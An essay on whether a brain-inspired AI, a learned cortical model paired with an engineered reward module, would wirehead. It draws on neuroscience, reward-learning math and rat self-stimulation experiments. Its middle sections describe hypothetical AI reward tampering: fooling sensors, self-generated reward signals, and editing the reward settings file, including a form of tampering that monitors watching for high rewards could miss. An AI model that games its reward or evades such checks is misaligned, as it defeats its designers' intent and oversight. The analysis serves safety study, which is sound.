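# Would a learned cortical model exploit its engineered reward source?

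## What is the proposed hybrid, and how could its learned part influence its reward?

One proposal for building a brain-like mind combines a learned cortical model with an engineered drive module. The cortical model is a neural network trained on recordings of real brains to predict the activity of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that handles much of perception, language and planning. Engineers then let the network act. Cortical recordings miss most of the machinery that makes an animal hungry, curious or lonely, so the drive module stands in for it. The drive module computes a reward signal, a number or a small set of numbers, and sends it to the cortical model. Learning then makes the cortical model more likely to repeat whatever came before a high reward.

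A system that learns from reward may come across a way to produce a high reward signal without food, discovery or company. This is usually called wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed levers to send current into their own brains.

### What the recordings leave out

The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, and the brainstem beneath it regulate hunger, thirst, sleep and temperature. The brainstem also holds most of the neuromodulatory nuclei, small clusters of cells that spread dopamine, serotonin and similar chemicals through the rest of the brain. Tyree and de Lecea (2017), in *Lateral Hypothalamic Control of the Ventral Tegmental Area*, link one part of the hypothalamus to feeding, sleep and drug-seeking, and describe its projections to a major dopamine area in the midbrain. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, write that stimulating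 particular groups of cells in these regions can cause thirst, itch or nausea in rodents.

These structures are hard to record because they are small and far from the surface. *Pontine Functional Connectivity Gradients*, a brain-imaging study of part of the brainstem, describes the region as a "worst-case scenario" for functional MRI (fMRI), which infers brain activity from blood oxygen. Its nuclei are tiny and tightly packed, and the signal is unusually noisy. The human hypothalamus is not much easier to image. Lee, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Functional Architecture of the Human Hypothalamus* that most fMRI studies have treated it as a single unit. With a stronger scanner and 104 volunteers, they divided it into four parts. Electrodes inside human heads go where surgeons need them. The atlas behind *Topographic Variation in Human Neurotransmitter Receptor Densities Explains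 Differences in Intracranial EEG* has 1,770 channels from 106 epilepsy patients, and its coverage figures are for cortex.

Models have the same gaps as the recordings they are trained on. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, a model trained and tested on over 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people. It predicts activity across the cortical surface and in eight regions below it, including the fluid-filled lateral ventricles, but not in the hypothalamus or brainstem. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) drew on recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons in the visual cortex of 73 mice, and reports that its models were still limited more by a shortage of data than by model size.

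The main exception to the lack of recordings from these regions also comes from the mouse. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 279 brain areas, including deep ones, made while mice turned a wheel to earn water. But the team placed its probes on a grid, which favors large regions over small ones, and did not identify which cells in the neuromodulatory areas release which chemical. The task also involves a very small part of what motivates a mouse. *BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026) turned these recordings into a test for brain models, and no method tried did well at all three parts: decoding behavior, predicting neural activity and identifying brain regions.

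Meshulam's team found responses to reward almost everywhere they looked in the mouse data, so a cortical model will learn a good deal about what cortex does *after* a reward arrives. But it can't learn from cortex alone the calculation that made water rewarding to that animal at that moment.

Nobody appears to have built a capable hybrid of this kind. TRIBE v2 treats the brain as what its developers call a "passive observer" and produces no behavior. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) points out that good predictions from such models, and from an earlier model of mouse visual cortex, do not reveal the mechanism that generates the activity. A network could therefore match every recording and still respond to a reward signal very differently from a cortex. The closest thing to a design is a theoretical paper, *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso,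 2026), which proposes training general-purpose models on human brain data alongside the usual text and images, and calls this path "largely unexplored" for high-level cognition.

### Learning and steering

The argument that a mind divides into a learned part and an engineered part comes mostly from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his online series on brain-like AI, Byrnes (2026) assigns more than 90% of the brain's volume to a "learning subsystem" made up of the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The output of these parts is useless at first and becomes useful through experience. The rest of the brain, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the "steering subsystem". The genome specifies its circuits, which hold the innate drives and issue the reward signals. On this view, the cortices of squirrels and humans run similar learning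 algorithms, but squirrels bury nuts and humans chase status because their steering subsystems reward different things.

Byrnes argues that the two subsystems even need separate senses. A mouse flees from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. The genome cannot attach that reflex to the visual cortex, because nobody can tell in advance which cortical neurons will come to represent expanding dark shapes, if any do. So the steering subsystem has its own crude visual system, the superior colliculus in the midbrain.

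Chen and Macosko point to whole-brain atlases in which the cortex and cerebellum repeat a modest set of cell types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a huge assortment of specialized ones. This is roughly what one would expect if the cortex and cerebellum were general learning machinery and the hypothalamus and brainstem ran on special-purpose rules. But Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for the idea, and Adam Marblestone, who endorses the division in the magazine *Asterisk*, is also expounding Byrnes and citing cell counts from Chen's group, so the three accounts are far from independent. The cell counts don't depend on Byrnes's idea, but they establish only that the hypothalamus and brainstem are diverse.

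One objection is that this division of the brain resembles the "triune brain", a discredited 1960s theory that the mammalian brain is a lizard's brain with newer parts added on top. Byrnes concedes the resemblance, but his reply seems adequate. He divides the parts by how they get their settings and doesn't claim that one is older. The earliest vertebrates already had both kinds.

*The prediction-error hypothesis of schizophrenia* reviews experiments in which researchers used light to silence one class of cells in the lateral hypothalamus. The animals learned less about cues that predicted reward and more about cues that predicted nothing of interest. So a supposedly fixed region helps determine what an animal learns. This may still be compatible with the theory, since a fixed rule can control learning elsewhere. Chen and Macosko also allow that drives shift with puberty, body fat and social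 rank. They compare these shifts to updating variables in a program. Marblestone, who is enthusiastic about the theory, still calls it "far from validated in its details".

The accuracy of the neuroscience matters less for the hybrid than it might seem, because engineers can build in the division whether or not it exists in the brain. They also don't have to copy the brain's drives. Byrnes thinks a capable system probably needs curiosity, at least early in training, but designers could also add hunger, social instincts or an urge to increase a company's bank balance. The brain's own drive systems remain largely unmapped, so the first drive modules would involve a lot of guesswork.

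### The loop

Suppose a laboratory builds a hybrid and gives it a small wheeled robot for a body. The cortical model takes in video and sound, predicts what will happen next, chooses a plan and turns the wheels. The drive module has a battery gauge and its own feed from the camera, with a simple face detector attached. It rewards a charged battery and friendly company. Several times a second, it calculates a reward and sends it to the cortical model. The reward changes the model's connections, which alters what the robot does next and therefore what the sensors pick up.

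A face detector, however, can't distinguish a friend from a stranger or warmth from politeness. Those concepts exist only as patterns of activity in the learned part. The brain seems to face the same problem. Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires, since no hardwired circuit could contain the concept "scientist". Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this with "Thought Assessors", small learned predictors that take in activity from the learning subsystem and forecast what the steering circuits are about to do. These would let an abstract thought trigger an innate reaction. This is a hypothesis, but reward that depends on internal comparisons does occur in nature. When a young songbird practices alone, some of its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to a song it has memorized from a tutor.

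The robot's designers might similarly attach a decoder to the cortical model, train the decoder to recognize the activity that occurs when someone is enjoying the robot's company, and feed its output to the drive module. The reward would then track company much better, but it would also depend partly on activity inside the cortical model, which it is supposed to train.

### Reward, value and prediction error

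Reward is what the drive module outputs at a given moment. A value estimate is the learned forecast of future reward for a situation, a thought or a plan. A corridor outside an occupied office gives the robot no reward, but the corridor's value estimate is high if a friend is usually in the office.

Learning runs on the gap between forecast and outcome. The reward prediction error, written δ, is

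δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward just received, V(now) is the value estimate for the situation the robot is leaving and V(next) the estimate for the one it is entering. The discount factor γ, a little below one, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. Say γ is 0.9 and the corridor's value estimate is 4. The robot opens the door, finds its friend, receives a reward of 1, and enters a room with a value of 5. The error is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 1.5. Things went better than forecast, so the corridor's estimate goes up, typically by a fraction of the error. If the friend is always there, the estimate settles at 5.5 and the error falls to zero.

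Marblestone notes that the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel reward prediction errors, so dopamine looks more like δ than like r. A reward that an animal fully expects should therefore produce little response. *Ventral pallidum GABA and glutamate neurons drive approach and avoidance* reports a similar effect, in which dopamine cells responded less when a reward resulted from the animal's own action. It hypothesizes that acting for a reward recruits inhibitory cells that damp the response to expected rewards.

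An error of 1.5 carries no information about its cause. Before the door opened, the robot may have turned left, played a tune and remembered yesterday's visit. Credit assignment determines which of these are strengthened. Many learning rules give the most credit to whatever happened most recently, so an irrelevant tune can get some. In a brain-like system, thoughts can get credit as well as movements.

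Blocking limits what can get credit for a reward. Suppose a lamp starts to light up just before the door opens, after the corridor's estimate has settled at 5.5. The lamp perfectly predicts the friend, but the corridor already predicts the friend fully, so the error is zero and the robot learns nothing about the lamp. Likewise, if the robot first stumbles on a shortcut when it already expects the full reward, there may be no error to reinforce the shortcut.

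### Three routes to the reward signal

Wireheading means producing the reward signal by a shortcut that bypasses what the signal was meant to track. Pursuing reward is not necessarily wireheading, even when the pursuit is greedy and very clever. For example, a robot rewarded for its friend's company might learn the friend's timetable and wait by the right door. This is not wireheading, because the robot gets the reward by actually getting the company.

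The boundary of wireheading is not always clear. Chen and Macosko compare people who eat refined sugar with an AI system that was supposed to win a boat race but instead drove in circles collecting power-ups. The boat's score counted the power-ups correctly, but it was the wrong measure of winning. Whether to call this wireheading is partly a matter of taste. The case is clearer when the drive module registers something false or no longer calculates what the designers specified. This could happen in the robot in three ways.

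The sensor route changes the output of the drive module's sensors. For example, if the robot parks in front of a hallway poster of a smiling nurse, its face detector fires and it receives the reward for company all afternoon. The robot only has to move around and happen to stop there; it doesn't need to understand where reward comes from.

On the internal-signal route, the drive module reads activity that the cortical model itself produces. The decoder responds to a pattern in that activity, whether or not camera input caused it. If the cortical model can imagine good company vividly enough to recreate the pattern, the robot can receive reward while sitting alone at its charging dock.

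The tampering route changes the drive module's code, settings or stored reward value. If the module runs on a computer that the robot can reach over the laboratory network, the robot might open the settings file and raise the reward for a smile from 1 to 1,000. Random exploration is unlikely to produce that edit, so tampering usually requires some knowledge of how the system works. Locking the settings file would not protect against daydreams, so each route needs its own defense.

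The cortical model would gain no net discounted prediction error by leaving the drive module alone and inflating its own value estimates. Suppose it raises the corridor's estimate from 5.5 to 50. The dock, one step earlier, has a settled value of 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95, so rolling from the dock into the corridor now gives an error of 0.9 × 50 − 4.95 = 40.05. The door then opens on the usual friend and the usual room, and the error is 1 + 4.5 − 50 = −44.5. Discounted by one step, this is −40.05, which exactly cancels the first error. The same happens with any inflated estimate, because the inflation is added in the first error and subtracted in the second.

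The drive module has delivered no extra reward, so the error is negative and lowers the estimate. If each visit corrects a tenth of the error, the corridor's estimate returns to within a point of its starting value after about forty visits. A crude form of credit assignment might strengthen the habit of inflating estimates before the correction arrives, but there is no extra reward to sustain the habit. The cortical model also cannot delay the correction indefinitely. To avoid a negative error while no reward comes in, each estimate has to exceed the one before by about 11%, and after fifty steps it would be nearly 200 times its starting size.

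This argument assumes that the reward doesn't depend on the cortical model's estimate of it. In Marblestone's account of the brain, the steering subsystem can use Thought Assessors to compute reward, and one of them predicts how rewarding a thought will be. A drive module with that design would base the reward partly on the cortical model's own estimate, so inflating the estimate would raise the actual reward through the internal-signal route.

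## When would a model trained to predict brain activity have a motive to influence reward?

Those routes matter only if something leads the cortical model to take them, and that depends mostly on how engineers connect it to the reward signal. They could join the same trained network to the same drive module in at least four ways:

- They could freeze its weights, the adjustable strengths of its connections, and feed in the drive module's signals as one more input alongside video and sound. Call this the frozen predictor.
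- They could let reward change the weights, as in the wheeled robot. This is the reward-trained model.
- They could have the network predict how much reward each available action would bring, and pick the action with the highest total. This is the planner.
- They could have it act so as to reduce its own prediction errors. This is the error minimizer.

Here, a system has a motive to influence reward if its training objective, or its rule for choosing actions, favors an action because it leads to reward. The system doesn't need to have feelings or intentions.

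### Prediction loss and expected reward

A network that learns to predict recorded brain activity typically minimizes a squared prediction loss:

L(θ) = average over t of ‖x(t+1) − f(x(1…t), c(t); θ)‖²

Here x is the recorded activity, f is the network's prediction and θ stands for the weights. The context c(t) is whatever the person or animal was seeing and hearing, plus any drive signals that the experimenters measured or estimated. A network that learns from reward maximizes expected discounted reward instead:

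J(θ) = E[r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …]

where E is an average over the ways things could turn out. The two can coexist in one system. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, fit a model of an agent's surroundings by squared error and train the agent's behavior on an objective that includes discounted reward.

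The prediction loss L contains no term that rises with reward. Even if the network has to predict the drive signals, it scores just as well for correctly predicting low reward as for correctly predicting high reward. The reward objective J, by contrast, rises with any action that causes reward, whether the reward comes from a friend or from a poster of a nurse.

Suppose the robot has a 2% chance of tilting its camera upward in any given minute, and two ceiling lamps and an air vent look enough like a face to set off the face detector. Each tilt brings a reward of 1. In the reward-trained model, one of the simplest learning rules raises the log-odds of a rewarded action, log(p/(1 − p)), by αr(1 − p), where p is the action's current probability, r is the reward, and α is a step size. With α at 0.5, ten rewarded tilts raise the chance of another from 2% to about 54%.

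The frozen predictor's weights are the same after the tenth tilt as they were before the first, so given the same inputs, the chance of a tilt is still 2%. But the inputs may differ, because they now include recent rewards. Many of the recorded animals were learning from reward, and a network that predicts their brain activity well may reproduce some of that learning. After a reward, it may predict the brain activity of an animal about to repeat what it just did. Tilting would then become more common while the reward remained in the network's input, and drop back afterwards.

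A predictor can also have an incentive to influence what it predicts, even without a reward term. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) gives an example with two random targets, both averaging zero. Zero is the best guess for each target on its own, but guessing above 0.5 for the first reduces the variance of the second. If that variance fell from 1 to 0.25, for example, guessing 0.6 for the first and 0 for the second would give an expected total loss of 1.36 + 0.25 = 1.61, compared with 2 for guessing zero both times. Whether a learner exploits this depends on how it is trained, and according to the paper, changing the training method can expose an incentive that previously had no effect.

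Recorded brain activity doesn't change in response to predictions, so the cortical model has no opportunity to influence its reward while it trains on recordings. It gains that opportunity if engineers keep training it on new data after it starts moving the robot, particularly if the training credits earlier outputs for lower losses later.

### Planning without a lucky accident

The reward-trained model has to stumble on the tilt before it can learn it, but a planner can find such an action by predicting its reward. Suppose the nurse poster is one step away and would set off the face detector at every step from then on. With γ at 0.9, the predicted total is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9. The friend's office is three steps away, there is a 60% chance that the friend is in, and a visit lasts ten steps, so the predicted total is about 2.8. The planner therefore goes to the poster, possibly for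 the first time. It can do this with frozen weights because the motive is in the rule it uses to select actions.

A network trained only on cortical recordings can't predict the drive module's output until engineers add a reward predictor and train it. A poor reward predictor might not predict that the poster would work, so this kind of planner can become more prone to wireheading as developers improve its predictions. Many formal arguments about agents seizing control of their reward concern planners like this one.

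The designers could instead score plans by the company the network predicts. If the network can tell a poster from real company, a poster would then add nothing to a plan's score. But this method requires a decoder, which can make mistakes of its own.

### Copying a person who would press the button

A frozen predictor can also seek reward because it imitates someone who does. Suppose engineers train it on one person's recordings, use its predicted motor activity to move a robot, and put the robot in front of a button that triggers the drive module. If the person would press the button, a good enough model will press it too. The loss L has no reward term, but decades of reward shaped the person's brain before the recordings were made, and the network learns to predict the resulting habits.

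The same could happen with animal data. A model trained on the Meshulam team's recordings of wheel-turning mice might turn a wheel whenever its context indicated thirst, even if the wheel had no connection to the drive module.

Unlike a reward learner, the frozen predictor doesn't get steadily better at pressing the button. If the model is accurate, the robot will have no interest in the button when the person it imitates has none. But people plan, and a programmer who felt the reward and understood the setup might open the drive module's settings file. A model imitating that programmer might do the same, even with its weights frozen.

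How likely the model is to have a motive to influence reward depends on the brain recordings used to train it. These offer little guidance, because volunteers in a scanner mostly watch, listen and lie still. The model would have to extrapolate far beyond this data to predict what people would do with direct access to their own reward.

### The dark room

The error minimizer has no reward objective. Of the four, it has the most direct support from a theory of the brain, predictive processing, which holds that the brain's core aim is to minimize prediction error. The brain can do this by changing its predictions to fit the world or by acting to make the world fit its predictions. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, the most comprehensive version of the theory, applies the idea to all living things. It defines surprise as the improbability of a sensory input under the organism's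 model, and free energy as an upper limit on surprise that the organism can compute.

The standard objection is that such a creature should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing happens in the room that it could fail to predict. Hunger wouldn't obviously make it leave, as Sun and Firestone point out in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). They cite the philosopher Colin Klein, who notes that a person lying in the dark could predict perfectly well that their hunger will get worse and that they will then die. Predicting hunger is different from being moved by it. In *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), Klein argues that predictive coding's solutions either fit the evidence badly or require too much computation.

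Proponents reply that surprise depends on what the agent expects (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012, *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*). In the notation of *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, the agent minimizes H(S|m), the unpredictability of its sensations S given its model m. The objection assumes that it minimizes H(S), their overall unpredictability. A person expects light, food and company, so a dark room is surprising and the person leaves. Friston and colleagues point out that some animals do expect dark rooms and live in caves.

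Two more replies appeared in 2020. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark propose in *Controlled Optimism* that organisms have built-in optimistic predictions. For example, an animal keeps expecting adequate blood glucose during a famine, and the growing error drives it to find food. Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent that minimizes error over a long period has to explore now to predict better later. In their mathematics, actions that are expected to yield information score higher.

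In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone answer the first reply by adding an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the dark room. The body would then stay exactly as predicted, but people would still leave. Proponents could add optimistic predictions about friends and hikes, but then "optimistic" means little more than "desired", and the theory was meant to do without desires. Pessimistic predictions are also a problem, because the theory implies that someone who expects to drink too much tonight should act to make that prediction true, whereas many people ask a friend to watch them. Even *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, which argues that the dark room problem is easy to dismiss, rejects the appeal to optimism, since an agent that expected to sit in the dark would count as optimistic for doing so.

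The objection seems strong against predictive processing as a theory of all human motivation, but it matters less to an engineer, who doesn't need such a theory. An error minimizer's behavior depends on what its model predicts and how readily it revises those predictions, and an engineer can set or test both.

### Would an error minimizer quiet its drive module?

Suppose the robot's prediction error includes errors about the reward signal. Its friend smiles at random about half the time, and the reward is 1 for a smile and 0 otherwise. The best prediction is then about 0.5, which gives a squared error of about 0.25 every time. When the robot faces the wall at its charging dock, the reward is steady and the error is zero. The dock also keeps its battery full, so it resembles the room with the drip. The easiest way for the robot to quiet its drive module may be to avoid its friend.

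If the reward signal still fluctuated at the dock, perhaps because the designers had built in periods of loneliness, the robot could gain from changing the settings file. Fixing the signal at any constant value, whether zero or 1,000, would remove the prediction error once the robot came to expect that value. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes a high-reward state as an AI agent's "dark room", and both the high-reward state and the dark room do satisfy an objective without the agent doing anything useful. But a reward maximizer would turn the signal up, while an error minimizer would only need to hold it constant. Engineers who watched for suspiciously high rewards could therefore miss an error minimizer's tampering.

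The proponents' reply applies here as well. People get hungry, lonely and bored, and a network trained on their brain activity may learn to expect the resulting changes. A flat drive signal would conflict with those expectations, and the network might act to restore the variation. This could continue indefinitely if its expectations were fixed, but if it kept learning, a few days of a flat signal could teach it to expect one, and its motive to leave the dock would fade.

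Experiments with artificial agents suggest that a model could learn to quiet a disturbance. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents only for reaching states that were probable given what they had already seen in the episode. They acknowledge that such an agent may settle into trivial behavior in a static world. In worlds that kept changing by themselves, the agents learned to clear rows in Tetris, shoot enemies in the video game Doom, and reach a safe room in a maze with pursuers, even though getting there meant more surprise at first.

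In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained agents to make the states they visited less varied. The agents, which could see only part of their surroundings, looked for moving objects and then learned to control them. So the curiosity that Seth and colleagues rely on to get an agent out of the dark room could also lead it to investigate the drive module and then silence it.

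Agents can also learn avoidance. When Jarne Ornia and colleagues subtracted a penalty for unpredictable behavior from the usual reward, their agents on a simulated highway slowed down and stopped overtaking. Average speed fell from 5.62 to 5.05 at the strongest penalty, and the drives lasted longer.

None of these agents had a drive module, and all of them learned from reward that came partly or entirely from predictability. They show that rewarding predictability can lead an agent to actively interfere with a source of unpredictability. A model trained to minimize prediction error would have a similar motive to influence its drive module if it kept learning, its training objective included errors in predicting the reward signal, and that signal were hard to predict. It would also need some way to reach the module or avoid whatever triggered it.

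### Could the cortical model do without reward?

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Jeff Hawkins argues that a machine modeled only on the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, would have no urge to preserve or copy itself unless its designers deliberately added one. In his view, the neocortex learns a model of the world that, like a map, has no goals of its own, while drives are built into older parts of the brain.

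Hawkins's argument is roughly right about the frozen predictor, except that a model trained on recorded brain activity could learn to imitate a particular person's habits. The network Hawkins has in mind learns about the world directly, so it would not pick these up. The argument is much weaker for a machine that does useful work. Hawkins accepts that robots sent to build on Mars would need goals, since otherwise they might do nothing. Their designers would have to supply a source of motivation, and the machine would then be more than a map. Hawkins also approves of the neocortex's ability to thwart the older brain, so even on this account the learned part doesn't always serve the older brain's drives.

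Reward may be necessary for thinking as well as for acting. Someone working on a difficult problem has to choose which part to try first and when to abandon an approach. Accurate prediction gives little help with these choices. If a person's predictions control what they do, either "I will keep trying this" or "I will give up" would come true once predicted. Choosing between them requires another signal of which is better, and reward can provide it. But a system that learns which thoughts are rewarded can also learn thoughts that are rewarded for the wrong reason.

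This reply is plausible, but nobody has shown how much a cortical model could do by prediction alone. Language models learn grammar and many facts that way, which supports Hawkins's view. Their developers then usually add reward training to make them better at long, difficult tasks. If cortical models are similar, a laboratory that starts with a frozen predictor will have a strong incentive to turn it into a reward-trained model or a planner.

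## What did self-stimulation in rats and mice show?

Rats and mice learn from reward, as a reward-trained cortical model would. Since the 1950s, researchers have given them levers that send current or light into the brain's reward circuits, a procedure called intracranial self-stimulation. The animals are in much the same position as a robot that can write to its own reward signal, except that a rat can press a lever without knowing anything about its brain.

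### An electrode in the wrong place

In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, tried to stimulate part of a rat's midbrain. He had little surgical experience. According to Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, an X-ray showed that the electrode in his first rat had ended up much too far forward. Olds switched on the current whenever the rat visited a particular corner, and the rat kept returning to it.

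Olds, quoted in Thompson's *James Olds* (1999), says the researchers could then draw the rat to a different corner within five minutes by stimulating it for each step in the right direction. After withholding food for a day, they put the rat in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms and stimulated it halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point and always stopped there, without going on to the food.

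In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), Olds and Milner let rats press a lever to send electric current into their own brains. On each day of testing, the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for half an hour, and the researchers recorded whether the rat pressed at least once in each 30-second interval (NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the procedure). SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of school revision notes, lists results for all 15 rats. The four with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the forebrain, pressed in 75–92% of the intervals when the lever worked and in 6–21% when it didn't. A rat with its electrode in the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers between the two halves of the brain, pressed in only 6% even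 when the lever worked.

Olds (1958) then mapped the effect in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, using 76 electrodes scattered through the midbrain and forebrain. Rats sought stimulation at 36 sites and avoided it at 11, while stimulation at the other 29 had no motivational effect. Pressing rates reached 7,000 an hour at one site in the midbrain and were often around 5,000 in the rear of the hypothalamus, but were only about 200 at the front of the forebrain. Each press gave at most half a second of current, so a rat had to let go and press again to get more.

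At the best sites, rats learned to use the pedal within a minute or two. After the first jolt, a rat would sniff around the box and handle whatever it came across until it stepped on the pedal again. After two or three presses, it stopped wandering. But Olds had made the pedal very easy to find. A rat stepped on it whenever it looked out of the box's only opening, and rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour even when it did nothing. A robot that has to stumble on a settings file would get no such help. The experiments measure how fast a reward learner adopts a shortcut after finding it, but they don't show how likely it is to find one.

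Some of Olds's colleagues doubted that the current was rewarding. They thought it might just excite the rats, so that a large animal in a small box kept hitting a big pedal, or that each jolt might leave something like an itch that the next one relieved. Olds tested this by having hungry rats run a maze for stimulation. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three. Nobody had stimulated them since the day before, so they had no itch to relieve, but had remembered where the stimulation was and went to get it.

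Self-stimulation was a problem for the leading theory of motivation, which held that all reward is the reduction of some drive. On that theory, an animal eats to reduce its hunger, and behavior generally tends toward less stimulation. Olds concluded that the brain could not work mainly to lower its own excitation, because the area that rats liked to excite was much larger than the area they avoided exciting. This objection does not rule out predictive processing, since a very active brain can still predict well. But a rat that presses a pedal 5,000 times an hour is clearly not seeking the unchanging, predictable input of a dark room.

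### Do rats press until they starve?

The popular claim that rats will press a lever for brain stimulation until they starve comes from experiments in which the rats could eat only at certain times. In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) measured how much food-deprived rats pressed a bar for food when they could also get brain stimulation. Shizgal's review, *On the neural computation of utility*, cites this experiment and a later one as evidence that rats will give up their only daily chance to eat if brief, intense stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus is always available.

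In Caltech's *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds describes rats that had access to a food pedal for 45 minutes a day, just long enough to eat what they needed to stay healthy. When they could also get brain stimulation during that time, they almost stopped eating, and Olds writes that they would have died if the experimenter had not stepped in.

Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, measured how long a rat would keep pressing if it could do so around the clock. Their single rat survived 20 days of unlimited access, averaging 29.2 presses a minute, or about 42,000 a day, and showed no sign of stopping when the researchers ended the test. The popular story seems to depend on the short mealtime. A rat that spends its 45 minutes at the stimulation pedal has to wait until the next day to eat, whereas a rat with food always at hand could press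 for hours and still have time for a meal.

Another possibility is that the current suppresses appetite. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested this by stimulating rats that didn't have to work for it. The rats ate and drank nearly as much as usual, which suggests that stimulation competes with food rather than suppressing hunger. In *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, rats received continuous stimulation of a major reward pathway for up to six weeks and lost weight only temporarily. The researchers argue that this refutes the idea that stimulation takes priority over the need to eat. But their rats had no control over the current and never had to choose between it and food, so the result supports Rossi and Stutz and doesn't contradict the starvation experiments.

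*Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every animal that ate when stimulated also stimulated itself at a high rate, and that going without food often made animals stimulate themselves more. Hunger could therefore make the lever more attractive at these sites.

### Why a lever can beat food

Food becomes less rewarding as an animal fills up, but brain stimulation often stays rewarding as the animal gets more of it. Shizgal notes that rats will work hard for stimulation without being deprived first. One of Olds's rats, with an electrode in the hypothalamus, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Electrodes in the forebrain gave a different result. A rat with one in the septal area pressed 1,000 times a day, whether it had access for one hour or all 24.

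Self-stimulation at some sites also still depended on the body's drives. Olds castrated one rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus, a structure in the forebrain, and then varied its testosterone by injection. The rat pressed for a current of 15 microamperes when its testosterone was high, but wouldn't press even for 55 when it was low.

A shortcut's effect depends on where it enters the circuit. The robot's designers might make company less rewarding after an hour or two so that the robot doesn't pester people. A poster that fooled the face detector would lose its appeal at the same rate as a real friend, because the false smile would pass through the same reward calculation. A robot that overwrote the final reward value would bypass that calculation and might never become sated.

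Learning may also bias the animal toward the lever. When an action brings an immediate reward and nothing of value afterwards, the reward prediction error is r − V, the reward minus the action's estimated value. Suppose a food pellet gives a reward of 1 and each repetition moves the estimate by a tenth of the error (a learning rate of 0.1). The first pellet raises the estimate from 0 to 0.1. The second gives an error of 0.9 and raises the estimate to 0.19. After ten pellets the estimate is about 0.65, and it approaches 1 as the error shrinks to 0.

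Addictive drugs raise dopamine even when an animal fully expects them. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish built a model of addiction on this observation. In simplified form, the error becomes

δ = max(r − V + D, D)

where D is the surge of dopamine that the drug causes. However high the estimate climbs, the error never falls below D. If D is 1 and r is 0, each press adds 0.1 to the estimate, which reaches 1 after ten presses and keeps going. After a hundred presses it is 10. At 5,000 presses an hour, it would be 500 by the end of the first hour.

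This runaway growth happens only if the extra dopamine enters after the brain has subtracted its forecast. If stimulation acted like an ordinary reward of 5, its value would level off at 5. The animal would still choose it over a pellet worth 1, so runaway growth isn't needed to explain why a rat ignores food. Raising the reward for a smile to 1,000 would increase the robot's value estimates only until they matched the new reward. If the robot could write to the prediction error itself, the estimates might never stop rising. Engineers would therefore have to protect the calculation of the error as well as the drive module.

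Blocking experiments can test Redish's model. If a drug always adds an error, an animal should learn about a second cue even when the first already fully predicts the reward. *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards* (Pascoli, Python and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results of such experiments. Animals learned about the second cue when researchers stimulated their dopamine neurons with light as an expected reward arrived, but not when the animals gave themselves cocaine. Direct stimulation can thus supply the extra error that the model needs, but cocaine, one of the drugs the model was meant to explain, apparently does not.

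An observation from Olds's early work also fits poorly with runaway values. Thompson quotes an account in which the first rat to use a lever pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter turned off the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. With the numbers above, some 300 presses would have raised the lever's value to 30, and seven unrewarded presses would have lowered it only to about 14. This isn't decisive, because a rat may recognize that the lever has stopped working faster than gradual learning would allow. Shizgal describes rats that adjust within a few trials when stimulation is removed from the end of a runway, even if they still get free stimulation at the start.

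### Teaching without rewarding

Redish's model assumes that a positive prediction error makes whatever came before it more valuable. Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, found that this may not always be true. They compared two rates of stimulation in rats whose dopamine neurons fired in response to blue light. One second of light at 20 pulses per second (20 Hz) roughly imitates a natural prediction error, although natural ones usually last 0.3 to 0.6 seconds. Stimulation at 50 Hz makes dopamine neurons fire faster than they naturally would.

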